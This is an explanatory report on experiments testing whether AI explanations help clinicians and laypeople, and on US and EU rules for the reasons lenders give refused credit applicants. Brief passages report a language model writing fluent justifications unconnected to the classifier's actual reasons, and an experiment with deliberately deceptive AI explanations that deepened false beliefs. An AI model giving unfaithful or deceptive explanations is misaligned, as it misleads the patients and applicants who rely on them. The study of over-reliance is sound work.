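With the standard model, adding heat maps raised the gain from 2.9 to 4.4 points, and the two intervals overlap for about two thirds of their width. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The maps came from SmoothGrad, which ranked pixels worse than chance in Hooker and colleagues' deletion tests. If its maps were also inaccurate here, the neurosurgeons lost nothing by ignoring them. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk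 of bias.

Dermatologists gained somewhat more from explanations in their own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists both with a prediction alone and with a prediction plus an explanation. With explanations, their average score for recognising melanomas and clearing harmless moles rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference in about 1 in 77 such studies). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study of a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations also increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Higher trust is useful only when the predictions are correct, and an average over all cases can't show whether trust rose for correct predictions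 or for wrong ones.

Lists of important features can do harm when the model is wrong. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants predicted people's incomes and classified short biographies. In the income task, they were right 61.1% of the time without AI, 60.6% with predictions explained by feature importance and 71.1% with predictions explained by similar examples. For the biographies, the figures were 60.0%, 64.4% and 71.2%. When the AI was wrong, participants with feature importance did worse than they had without AI. The analysis was exploratory and the standard errors were three to five percentage points, but the results suggest that the kind of explanation people get can matter as much as whether they get one.

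### A placebo explanation

Unlike the experiments above, the one in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) gave 796 online workers importance scores that the researchers knew to be false. The models predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. In each of ten rounds, a participant saw bar charts explaining two models and chose the one they expected to predict better. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was always the right answer.

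Each participant saw only one kind of explanation: SHAP scores, the actual weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso regression), or, in the control group, random bars that the researchers called a "placebo explanation". Half of the conditions used 19 features, and the other half added eight more, many of them blank for a given listing.

| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
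|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The charts also displayed each model's error on the listing, which may explain why the figure was as high as 60.2% even though random bars contain no information. Always picking the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of the ten rounds with 19 features and in six with 27. Participants with random bars were right almost exactly that often, so they may have ignored the bars, although Dinu and colleagues regard this as speculation.

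SHAP beat the placebo by only 3 points with 19 features but by 9 with 27. The ridge weights were accurate because they were the model itself, yet with 27 features they led to 13.5 points fewer correct choices than the placebo's random bars did. An accurate explanation can be worse for readers than a meaningless one, at least when they are novices who don't know how to read it. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the placebo itself did harm. The task, choosing between two price models, is also very different from deciding what to do about a patient.

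### Written explanations of skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared heat maps with plain-language explanations. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a different title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. The AI gave the right answer for ten of each participant's photographs and the wrong answer for two.

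Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. On average, AI help raised the share of correct answers from 69.7% to 75.8%. The next table shows the change for each type of help, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
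|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heat map had little effect, but the text made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated that a wrong prediction did 4.8 points more harm with text than with no explanation (95% interval 0.3 to 9.3).

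The text still came out ahead overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a worse AI, the gains and losses would cancel when

4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p), so p = 57.5%

where p is the share of correct predictions. This treats all answers as equally important. At the experiment's 83.3%, the text does more harm than good once an answer lost to a wrong prediction costs more than 3.7 times what an answer gained from a right one is worth. A melanoma that someone dismisses as harmless could easily pass that mark, although some of the lost answers were harmless moles that would only have led to an unnecessary appointment.

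In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task: they named the disease in photographs of many skin conditions by typing free-text answers. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 points. They gained 25.8 points when shown the prediction alone and 17.7 when shown the prediction with text, though the difference could be due to chance (the interval runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 better). Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures for the published paper.

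Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any type of explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors. This may be partly true, but the physicians started with only 11.5% of answers right, so their accuracy couldn't fall by more than 11.5 points, however often they followed bad advice. The laypeople started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much more.

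The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The share of "deferential" participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (interval 0.4 to 13.0). Participants counted as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. But being wrong whenever the AI is wrong means agreeing with it only if there are two possible answers. This task had hundreds of possible diagnoses, so a student who rejected the AI's wrong answer and then typed a different wrong one also counted as deferential. The comparison therefore measures a mixture of deference and lack of skill.

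Text did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better sign of whether they were right. The correlation between the two was close to zero (0.08) without AI and 0.49 with text. A doctor who can tell when she might be wrong can ask a colleague, but the experiment didn't test whether the physicians would.

### Fluent text and feature importance

In this experiment, one model classified the mole and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for the result. These justifications were not feature-importance scores, and nothing tied them to the reasons behind the prediction. In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless but unusual-looking mole for a melanoma. The written justification was that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a standard sign of melanoma, but nobody knows whether the classifier used it.

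Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness by comparing them with the photograph. Their ratings therefore show whether a text was medically sound, not whether it described the model accurately. Laypeople weren't sensitive even to medical soundness. When the AI was right, they trusted poor texts more than poor heat maps or poorly chosen photographs.

Xu and colleagues therefore tested what happens when an explanation is easy to read and its accuracy is unknown. This is still relevant to feature importance, because companies can use a language model to turn a list of SHAP scores into a paragraph. The paragraph will probably persuade more readers than the list, whether or not the scores are accurate.

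The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which participants saw an AI's verdict that something was true or false, either alone or with an explanation. A false verdict moved their beliefs further towards the falsehood when it came with a deliberately deceptive explanation than when it appeared alone. False explanations can therefore add to the harm of a false answer.

### Measuring over-reliance

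Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give different results. Many compare how often people are right with and without AI on cases where the AI is wrong. In a hypothetical example, laypeople get 70 of 100 such cases right alone and 50 with the AI, while doctors on a harder task get 12 of 100 right alone and none with the AI. The laypeople's accuracy falls by more percentage points (20 versus 12), but the doctors lose a larger share of the answers they got right alone (100% versus about 29%).

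Counting how often people agree with a wrong output avoids this problem, but the count includes mistakes they would have made anyway. The clearest measure is how many correct answers people abandon after seeing the AI's output, which requires them to record an answer beforehand.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 prescribing problems with five possible drugs each. For each problem, the students recorded their beliefs by dividing 100 percentage points among the drugs, then did so again after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the students in an earlier test.

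The size of the change shows how reliable a student takes the adviser to be. Suppose she has no idea and gives each drug 20%. If the adviser is right 73% of the time and its errors fall equally on the other four drugs, Bayes' rule tells her to put

0.2 × 0.73 / (0.2 × 0.73 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.27/4) = 73%

on the drug it recommends. If she puts 88% on it, she is treating it as right 88% of the time. With explanations, the students behaved as if GPT-4o were right 88.2% of the time when it was in fact right, and 79.2% of the time when it was wrong. They noticed some difference between good and bad advice, but they trusted even the bad advice more than the adviser's average record justified.

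Explanations raised the accuracy of the students' choices by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong, for an average gain of 3.3. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy more if GPT-4o expressed uncertainty by giving probabilities for its top two drugs (6.6 points) than if it named a single drug (3.1 points). Khanna and colleagues think that a persuasive explanation leads readers to treat a cautious probability as a certainty. The students also became more confident when the advice was wrong.

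Wrong advice with an explanation most hurt students who were competent but unsure, lowering their accuracy by 12.4 points. Novices who were confident without good reason gained most overall. The harm to competent students seems to contradict the finding that expertise protects people, but these students also start with more correct answers that wrong advice could change.

### Radiologists who read a model's reasoning

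Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They asked 101 American radiologists, averaging 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

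The radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were right most often. They outperformed those who worked alone by 12.2 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), those given the standard answer by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), and those given the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures give little support for this when the comparison is with the standard answer. The table shows how often radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis. "Sound" and "unsound" describe the explanation's medical content.

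| Format | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, unsound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, unsound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

When the advice was wrong, radiologists followed it in about 30% of cases, whether they saw the standard answer or the step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning helped them reject errors only in comparison with the list, which did a lot of harm. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was unsound than when it was sound, which suggests that they weren't judging the advice mainly by its reasons. But the groups of cases being compared contain different patients, so small differences between them mean little.

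GPT-4 also gave better advice when it reasoned step by step, diagnosing 16 of the 20 patients correctly, compared with 15 when it gave the standard answer. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so the extra correct case could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage. Spitzer and colleagues checked for this with a statistical model that allowed for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, and step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage over the standard answer (P = 0.016). They found no significant benefit in a second check, which included only the patients whom GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this excludes the patients for whom the format made the most difference.

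The standard answer averaged 63 words and often gave a brief reason for its prediction, so the experiment compares short text with long text. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so anything that made the radiologists follow it more often would tend to improve their results.

The clearest evidence that text can help people reject errors comes from outside medicine. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) with different kinds of AI support.

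| Support | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations led participants to accept more right answers and recover from more wrong ones. Recovery differed significantly across the four groups (p < 0.001), but even the best group recovered no more than half the time. In an earlier version of this research, Cohen, Feng and Bloch reported the opposite for abstract visual puzzles, where written explanations raised confidence and made it harder to recover from errors.

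### What each experiment varied

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Was the explanation accurate about the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Standard and biased models, with and without heat maps | Probably, and it revealed the bias |
| Dinu and colleagues | Real and random importance scores | Yes for the linear models' weights, no for the random bars |
| Xu and colleagues | Right and wrong predictions with four kinds of display | Unknown |
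| Khanna and colleagues | Right and wrong advice, with and without text | Unknown |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Three formats of text, with right and wrong diagnoses | Unknown |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Four kinds of support, with right and wrong answers | Unknown |

None of these experiments compared how clinicians respond to accurate and inaccurate explanations of the same prediction, although the claim that inaccurate explanations harm patients depends on that comparison. The model that Jabbour and colleagues trained to predict age would be ideal for it. Researchers could show some clinicians the true map, with the spine marked, and others a false map, with the lungs marked. The second group could not notice the fault, but since the true map helped so little, they might not do much worse than the first.

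In existing experiments, heat maps changed average results by only a point or two, which makes great harm at the bedside seem less likely. The experiments didn't include engineers or auditors who study many maps to judge a model, and they may depend on the maps far more. Written explanations clearly change decisions, so their accuracy matters more.

### Why explanations help some readers and mislead others

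An explanation should help people when checking it is easier than solving the problem. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos and her colleagues use this idea to account for earlier experiments in which explanations didn't reduce over-reliance. Some tasks were easy enough to do without help, and in the hard ones, the explanation was often as difficult to understand as the task.

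This fits the LSAT result well, since everything needed to judge an argument is on the page, and following a line of reasoning is usually easier than constructing one. It also fits the mole result, where GPT-4V often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see, such as an irregular border. A layperson who reads this explanation looks at the mole again, finds something irregular and concludes that the explanation is right.

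Some explanations are easy to check except for their most important claim. In one of Khanna and colleagues' examples, a 68-year-old man has had a heart attack and needs a drug for his blood fats. The explanation lists his laboratory values and compares them with the recommended limits, which a student can verify in seconds. It then states that drugs of one type should come first for a patient like him. The recommendation depends on this claim, but a student who needs the advice is unlikely to know whether it is true.

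Zhang (2024) found that feature-based explanations reduced over-reliance when decisions were easy but not when they were difficult. This is discouraging for medicine and credit scoring, since people mostly want a model's help with difficult cases.

Expertise changes what a reader can check. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the explanation against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues tested were experts too, and the biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. They knew how to recognise pneumonia, but they also needed to recognise a faulty model from a coloured patch, which medical training doesn't teach.

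The format of the explanation made a large difference even among specialists. When the first of five listed diagnoses was wrong and its explanation was also unsound, radiologists who saw the list adopted that diagnosis 80% of the time. The list was about as long as the step-by-step reasoning, so length alone can't explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth.

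### Showing less, or showing it later

If people accept explanations without checking them, a designer can give them only part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. They received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. People can check the answer themselves in both tasks, so the method may not work for a layperson looking at a mole.

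Another option is to show the AI's output only after the person has given an answer. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to give their first answer either before or after seeing it. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the prediction and its written explanation first than when they answered first. Among laypeople, the share was about 8 points higher, although this could be chance. But everyone answered twice, and the order made no significant difference to how many of the second diagnoses were right among either physicians or laypeople.

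## Credit: the reasons a refused applicant receives

A refused borrower usually depends on an explanation more than a doctor does. A doctor who distrusts a heat map can examine the patient again, but a borrower can't see the lender's model and often knows only what the lender tells her. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to a statement of the specific reasons for the refusal, known as an adverse action notice. Lenders must also provide one when they close an account, change its terms for the worse or refuse to raise a credit limit.

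### From a score to a list of reasons

A lender may use a model that estimates the probability p that an applicant will default, and refuse anyone whose estimate is too high. It can explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant and dividing the difference in estimated risk among the features. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes one such method, B-Shap, which measures risk in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which lenders typically fit such models. B-Shap is easier to compute than SHAP because it fills in unknown features with values from only the reference applicant instead of many people.

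Suppose a model uses only card utilisation u, in per cent, and the number of missed payments m, and that each makes the other worse (all the numbers are invented):

log-odds = constant + 0.02u + 0.3m + 0.01um

The applicant has utilisation u = 80 and m = 2 missed payments, and the reference applicant has u = 30 and m = 0, so her log-odds are 3.2 higher. If the software changes utilisation from the reference value to hers first, the log-odds rise by 1.0, and changing missed payments then adds 2.2. In the opposite order, missed payments add 1.2 and utilisation then adds 2.0. Averaged over the two orders, utilisation contributes 1.5 and missed payments contribute 1.7, so missed payments become the first reason.

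The lender then sets aside the features that lowered her risk, ranks the others and turns the top few into phrases. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) shows this step for a credit card model, using one customer's Shapley values to pick the three likeliest reasons for declining further credit. The wording of the reasons can also change their order. If three columns record late payments in different periods and each adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while utilisation adds 0.9, utilisation ranks first when each feature is listed separately. If the lender combines the three columns into one reason, "late payments", that reason ranks first with 1.2.

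Lenders sometimes refuse an applicant for a reason other than her score, and then even a perfect explanation of the score would give the wrong reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under ECOA, covers two such cases in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

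ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a mortgage application from a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and enough income. The bank refused because it couldn't determine whether the income would continue, and asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal advised against this because the income was sufficient. It also advised against "immigration status" because the bank's concern was whether the income would last. An applicant who believed she earned too little might look for a better-paid job instead of gathering evidence that she could keep her current one.

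### Average applicants and applicants who barely passed

For credit scores, the commentary says a lender may identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The two methods can produce different lists of factors. In the following invented example, the pass mark is 600 points and the applicant has 560.

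| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 150 | 185 | 35 | 160 | 10 |
| Card utilisation | 130 | 155 | 25 | 150 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 120 | 135 | 15 | 135 | 15 |
| Recent applications | 160 | 165 | 5 | 160 | 0 |
| Total | 560 | 640 | 80 | 605 | 45 |

The refused applicant's main problem is payment history when the lender compares her with all applicants, but card utilisation when it compares her with those who barely passed. In the second comparison, payment history drops to third place. Both lists of reasons are accurate, and the lender may send either. The second seems more useful to someone who wants to pass next time, because the people she is compared with had only just enough points.

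She can't learn from either list how to gain the missing 40 points. If her utilisation matched that of applicants who barely passed, she would score 580 and still fail. If clearing her cards raised her points for utilisation from 130 to 175, she would score 605 and pass. The lender can find this out only by rescoring her with changed values.

The commentary also doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who reads "card utilisation" may therefore not know whether she used her cards too much or too little, and the lender doesn't have to state in the notice which comparison group it used.

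Both accepted methods assume that each factor has its own score, as it does on a scorecard. A model made of a thousand decision trees has no separate scores, so the lender has to calculate each factor's contribution and show that its results are "substantially similar" to those of one of the accepted methods. Researchers are still studying which applicants a refused applicant should be compared with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) cites a companion study of refused applicants and comparable applicants who passed.

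### What American law requires

Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender may not simply refer to its internal standards or write that the applicant's score was too low. According to the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The number of reasons is not fixed, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

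The rule puts accuracy ahead of plausibility. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for refusing her, the lender has to disclose it, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The requirement that she understand the reasons is weaker. The lender has to be specific enough for her to know what it considered, but it doesn't have to explain what she could do about it.

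The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) can require a second list. A lender that uses a credit score in a refusal must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so disclosing them doesn't satisfy ECOA. An applicant may therefore receive two lists that differ even though both are correct. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call ECOA the only binding American rule on explainability, but that overlooks the FCRA's list. The FCRA's notice requirements also cover employers, landlords and insurers who use consumer reports.

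### Two circulars on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) states that lenders must give refused applicants accurate reasons whatever model they use, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. Lenders may not use a model if they can't give accurate reasons with it. A footnote describes post hoc explanations as approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate, and warns that this may not be possible for less interpretable models. The footnote covers methods such as SHAP and LIME, although it doesn't name them.

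Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not tick the closest item on the agency's sample checklist of common reasons if it isn't the real reason. For example, if a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule, even if the lender believes that profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit line because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop or the goods.

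The profession example shows how a reason can become inaccurate when an employee writes the letter. SHAP could correctly rank profession first, and the employee could then describe it in terms of income because that sounds more sensible. Tests of explanation methods wouldn't detect this error, since SHAP's ranking was correct.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but told its staff not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime (America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) thinks lawyers can still use them in court.

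Lenders must still give accurate reasons after the withdrawal, because the circulars were statements of policy that created no new legal requirements. Most of their content came from the regulation and its commentary. The withdrawal did remove the explicit warning that lenders must be able to validate post hoc explanations, but it is hard to describe the factors behind a refusal accurately without some form of validation.

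In April 2026, the CFPB also changed Regulation B itself. Its summary on the page for *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices:

- The CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

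These changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). Fair-housing groups and two companies have sued to overturn them, and written arguments will continue until January 2027. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the changes while the case is pending. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

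### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many kinds of automated decisions, including credit decisions. Article 15 gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Where it permits one, for example because a contract requires it, the person can usually give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

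Chung and colleagues summarise a long dispute among lawyers about whether this amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding. One group of scholars inferred a right to an explanation from the articles and the recital together, while another saw only a right to know how the system works in general.

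The Court of Justice of the European Union has since settled part of this dispute in two credit cases. In the first, decided in December 2023, a German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, gave the lender her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could have been left without an explanation, because the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked and the agency could say it hadn't made the decision.

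In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the credit agency claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

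This judgment requires explanations to be both understandable and accurate, as Hooker and colleagues asked, but the Court did not say how to check an explanation's accuracy when the model is too complex to read.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers the high-risk systems listed in one of the Act's annexes, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems in this annex to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the definition of a high-risk system,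 so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can use it before December 2027.

### Tests of explanation tools on lending models

A lender that wants to validate the reasons it gives applicants has to choose an explanation tool and test it. The best-known evaluation of these tools is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a joint project between Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a non-profit that tests financial technology. The researchers built credit models ranging from simple to complex and applied tools from seven companies and several open-source ones, including SHAP. They judged the tools by fidelity (whether they describe the model correctly), consistency (whether they agree with each other) and usability (whether the output helps a lender meet its legal duties). Some tools gave reliable information even about complex models, but none was best for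 every task.

Consistency is the easiest of these criteria to check, because it only requires running several tools on the same model and comparing the results. But tools that fill in missing features in the same way can share the same fault, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. Tools can also disagree without any of them being wrong. In the scorecard example, a tool that compares the applicant with all applicants and one that uses only those who barely passed could correctly give different first reasons.

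Lenders also retrain their models. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models of credit card default that differed only in their random seed and compared how SHAP ranked the features in each. How consistent a feature's scores were depended on its importance. The study compared global rankings, so it doesn't show how often an individual applicant's first reason would change.

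None of these tests measures how often real letters are wrong. FinRegLab's team built its models for the study, and the simulation by Bank of England staff used invented borrowers. Measuring the error rate would require access to a lender's model, its refused applicants and the letters it sent them. Lenders and bank examiners could measure it, but outside researchers rarely can. In May 2026, the CFPB further limited what outsiders can learn by removing the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans.

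### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences, and customer service staff couldn't explain them. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

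The department published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. After analysing data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, the department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. Differences between spouses came from factors such as their credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances would give them the same limit, but the bank assessed each person's own credit record. The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

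The evidence in the case fits a missing explanation better than a biased algorithm, though people often cite it as an example of bias. The bank could give reasons for its decisions when the regulator asked, but the customers hadn't received them. A customer who accepts a card with a low limit generally hasn't suffered an "adverse action" under Regulation B, so the bank doesn't owe her reasons. A short list of reasons for each spouse might have answered many of the complaints, but determining whether the bank treated women worse required data on all the applicants.

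### Enforcement over wrong and generic reasons

American courts were rejecting vague reasons long before lenders used machine learning. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court found it inadequate to tell a refused applicant that his "credit references are insufficient", because he couldn't tell from this what was wrong with his record. The 2022 circular cites this judgment for the notices' two purposes, protecting and educating consumers.

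A clear case of false reasons hiding discrimination involved employees rather than a model. In 2023, the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million in penalties and compensation. It found that staff had singled out credit card applicants whose surnames suggested that they were Armenian American, refused some of them and given them false reasons. Applicants who believed those reasons would have had no cause to suspect discrimination.

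State authorities have begun to bring cases about lenders' models. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that, among other things, its automated underwriting had discriminatory effects and its refusal notices were inadequate. Before the withdrawals of 2025, CFPB examiners were also looking at how lenders derive the reasons they give applicants. A law firm's note on LexBlog called one of the agency's supervisory reports its clearest direction yet on how to derive adverse action notices from machine-learning models.

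No public case so far appears to involve a method such as SHAP wrongly identifying the factors a credit model used. As in medicine, the lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because a refused applicant can't detect such an error from the refusal letter, and an examiner would find it only by testing the model.

### What a wrong reason costs the applicant

The most direct harm from an inaccurate explanation is that the applicant works on the wrong problem. For example, she may stop missing payments but leave her card balance high. If she applies again and is refused, she has lost months and may have had to borrow at a higher rate in the meantime.

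A wrong reason can also leave an error in her credit file uncorrected. Suppose her utilisation looks high because the file includes a card that belongs to someone with a similar name. If the letter gives utilisation as the reason, she checks the file and finds the card. That reason is accurate because the model used the entry, even though the entry is false. If the letter gives her income as the reason instead, she doesn't check, and the card counts against her with every other lender that uses the same file. This harm can last longer and involve more lenders than a misdirected effort to improve her score. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* treats the notices as part of a wider system for challenging decisions based on inaccurate data.

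The third harm is undetected discrimination. Congress expected that lenders who have to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. This works only if lenders who give false explanations run some risk of being caught. One letter rarely reveals discrimination, since a reason such as postcode can look harmless until someone compares many applicants. If a model relies on postcode and an explanation method attributes part of its influence to correlated features such as income, even an auditor with thousands of letters could miss the pattern.

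An accurate reason has also carried less legal weight at the federal level since July 2026. Under the new commentary, quoted in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a neutral factor violates ECOA only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. A letter can show that postcode was a principal reason, but not what the lender intended. Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) adds that the CFPB has closed all open examinations and investigations that relied on the old test. Other federal and state laws against discrimination may still apply.

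### True reasons and useful ones

A reason can be true of the model and still give the applicant nothing to act on. In the scorecard example, the applicant lost 15 points for the length of her credit history, which only time will change. Few people would change their profession to get a credit card. Such reasons still have some value, because she can stop trying to fix what she can't change and apply to a lender that doesn't consider her profession. She can also complain if she thinks the factor is unfair or the data are wrong.

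Paying off her cards would raise the applicant's score from 560 to 605, even though payment history is the main reason for her refusal when the lender compares her with all applicants. A letter that gave only the cards as the reason would contain the most useful advice, but it would break the American rule by leaving out a principal reason. She needs two separate statements, one about what lowered her score and one about what would raise it enough for approval.

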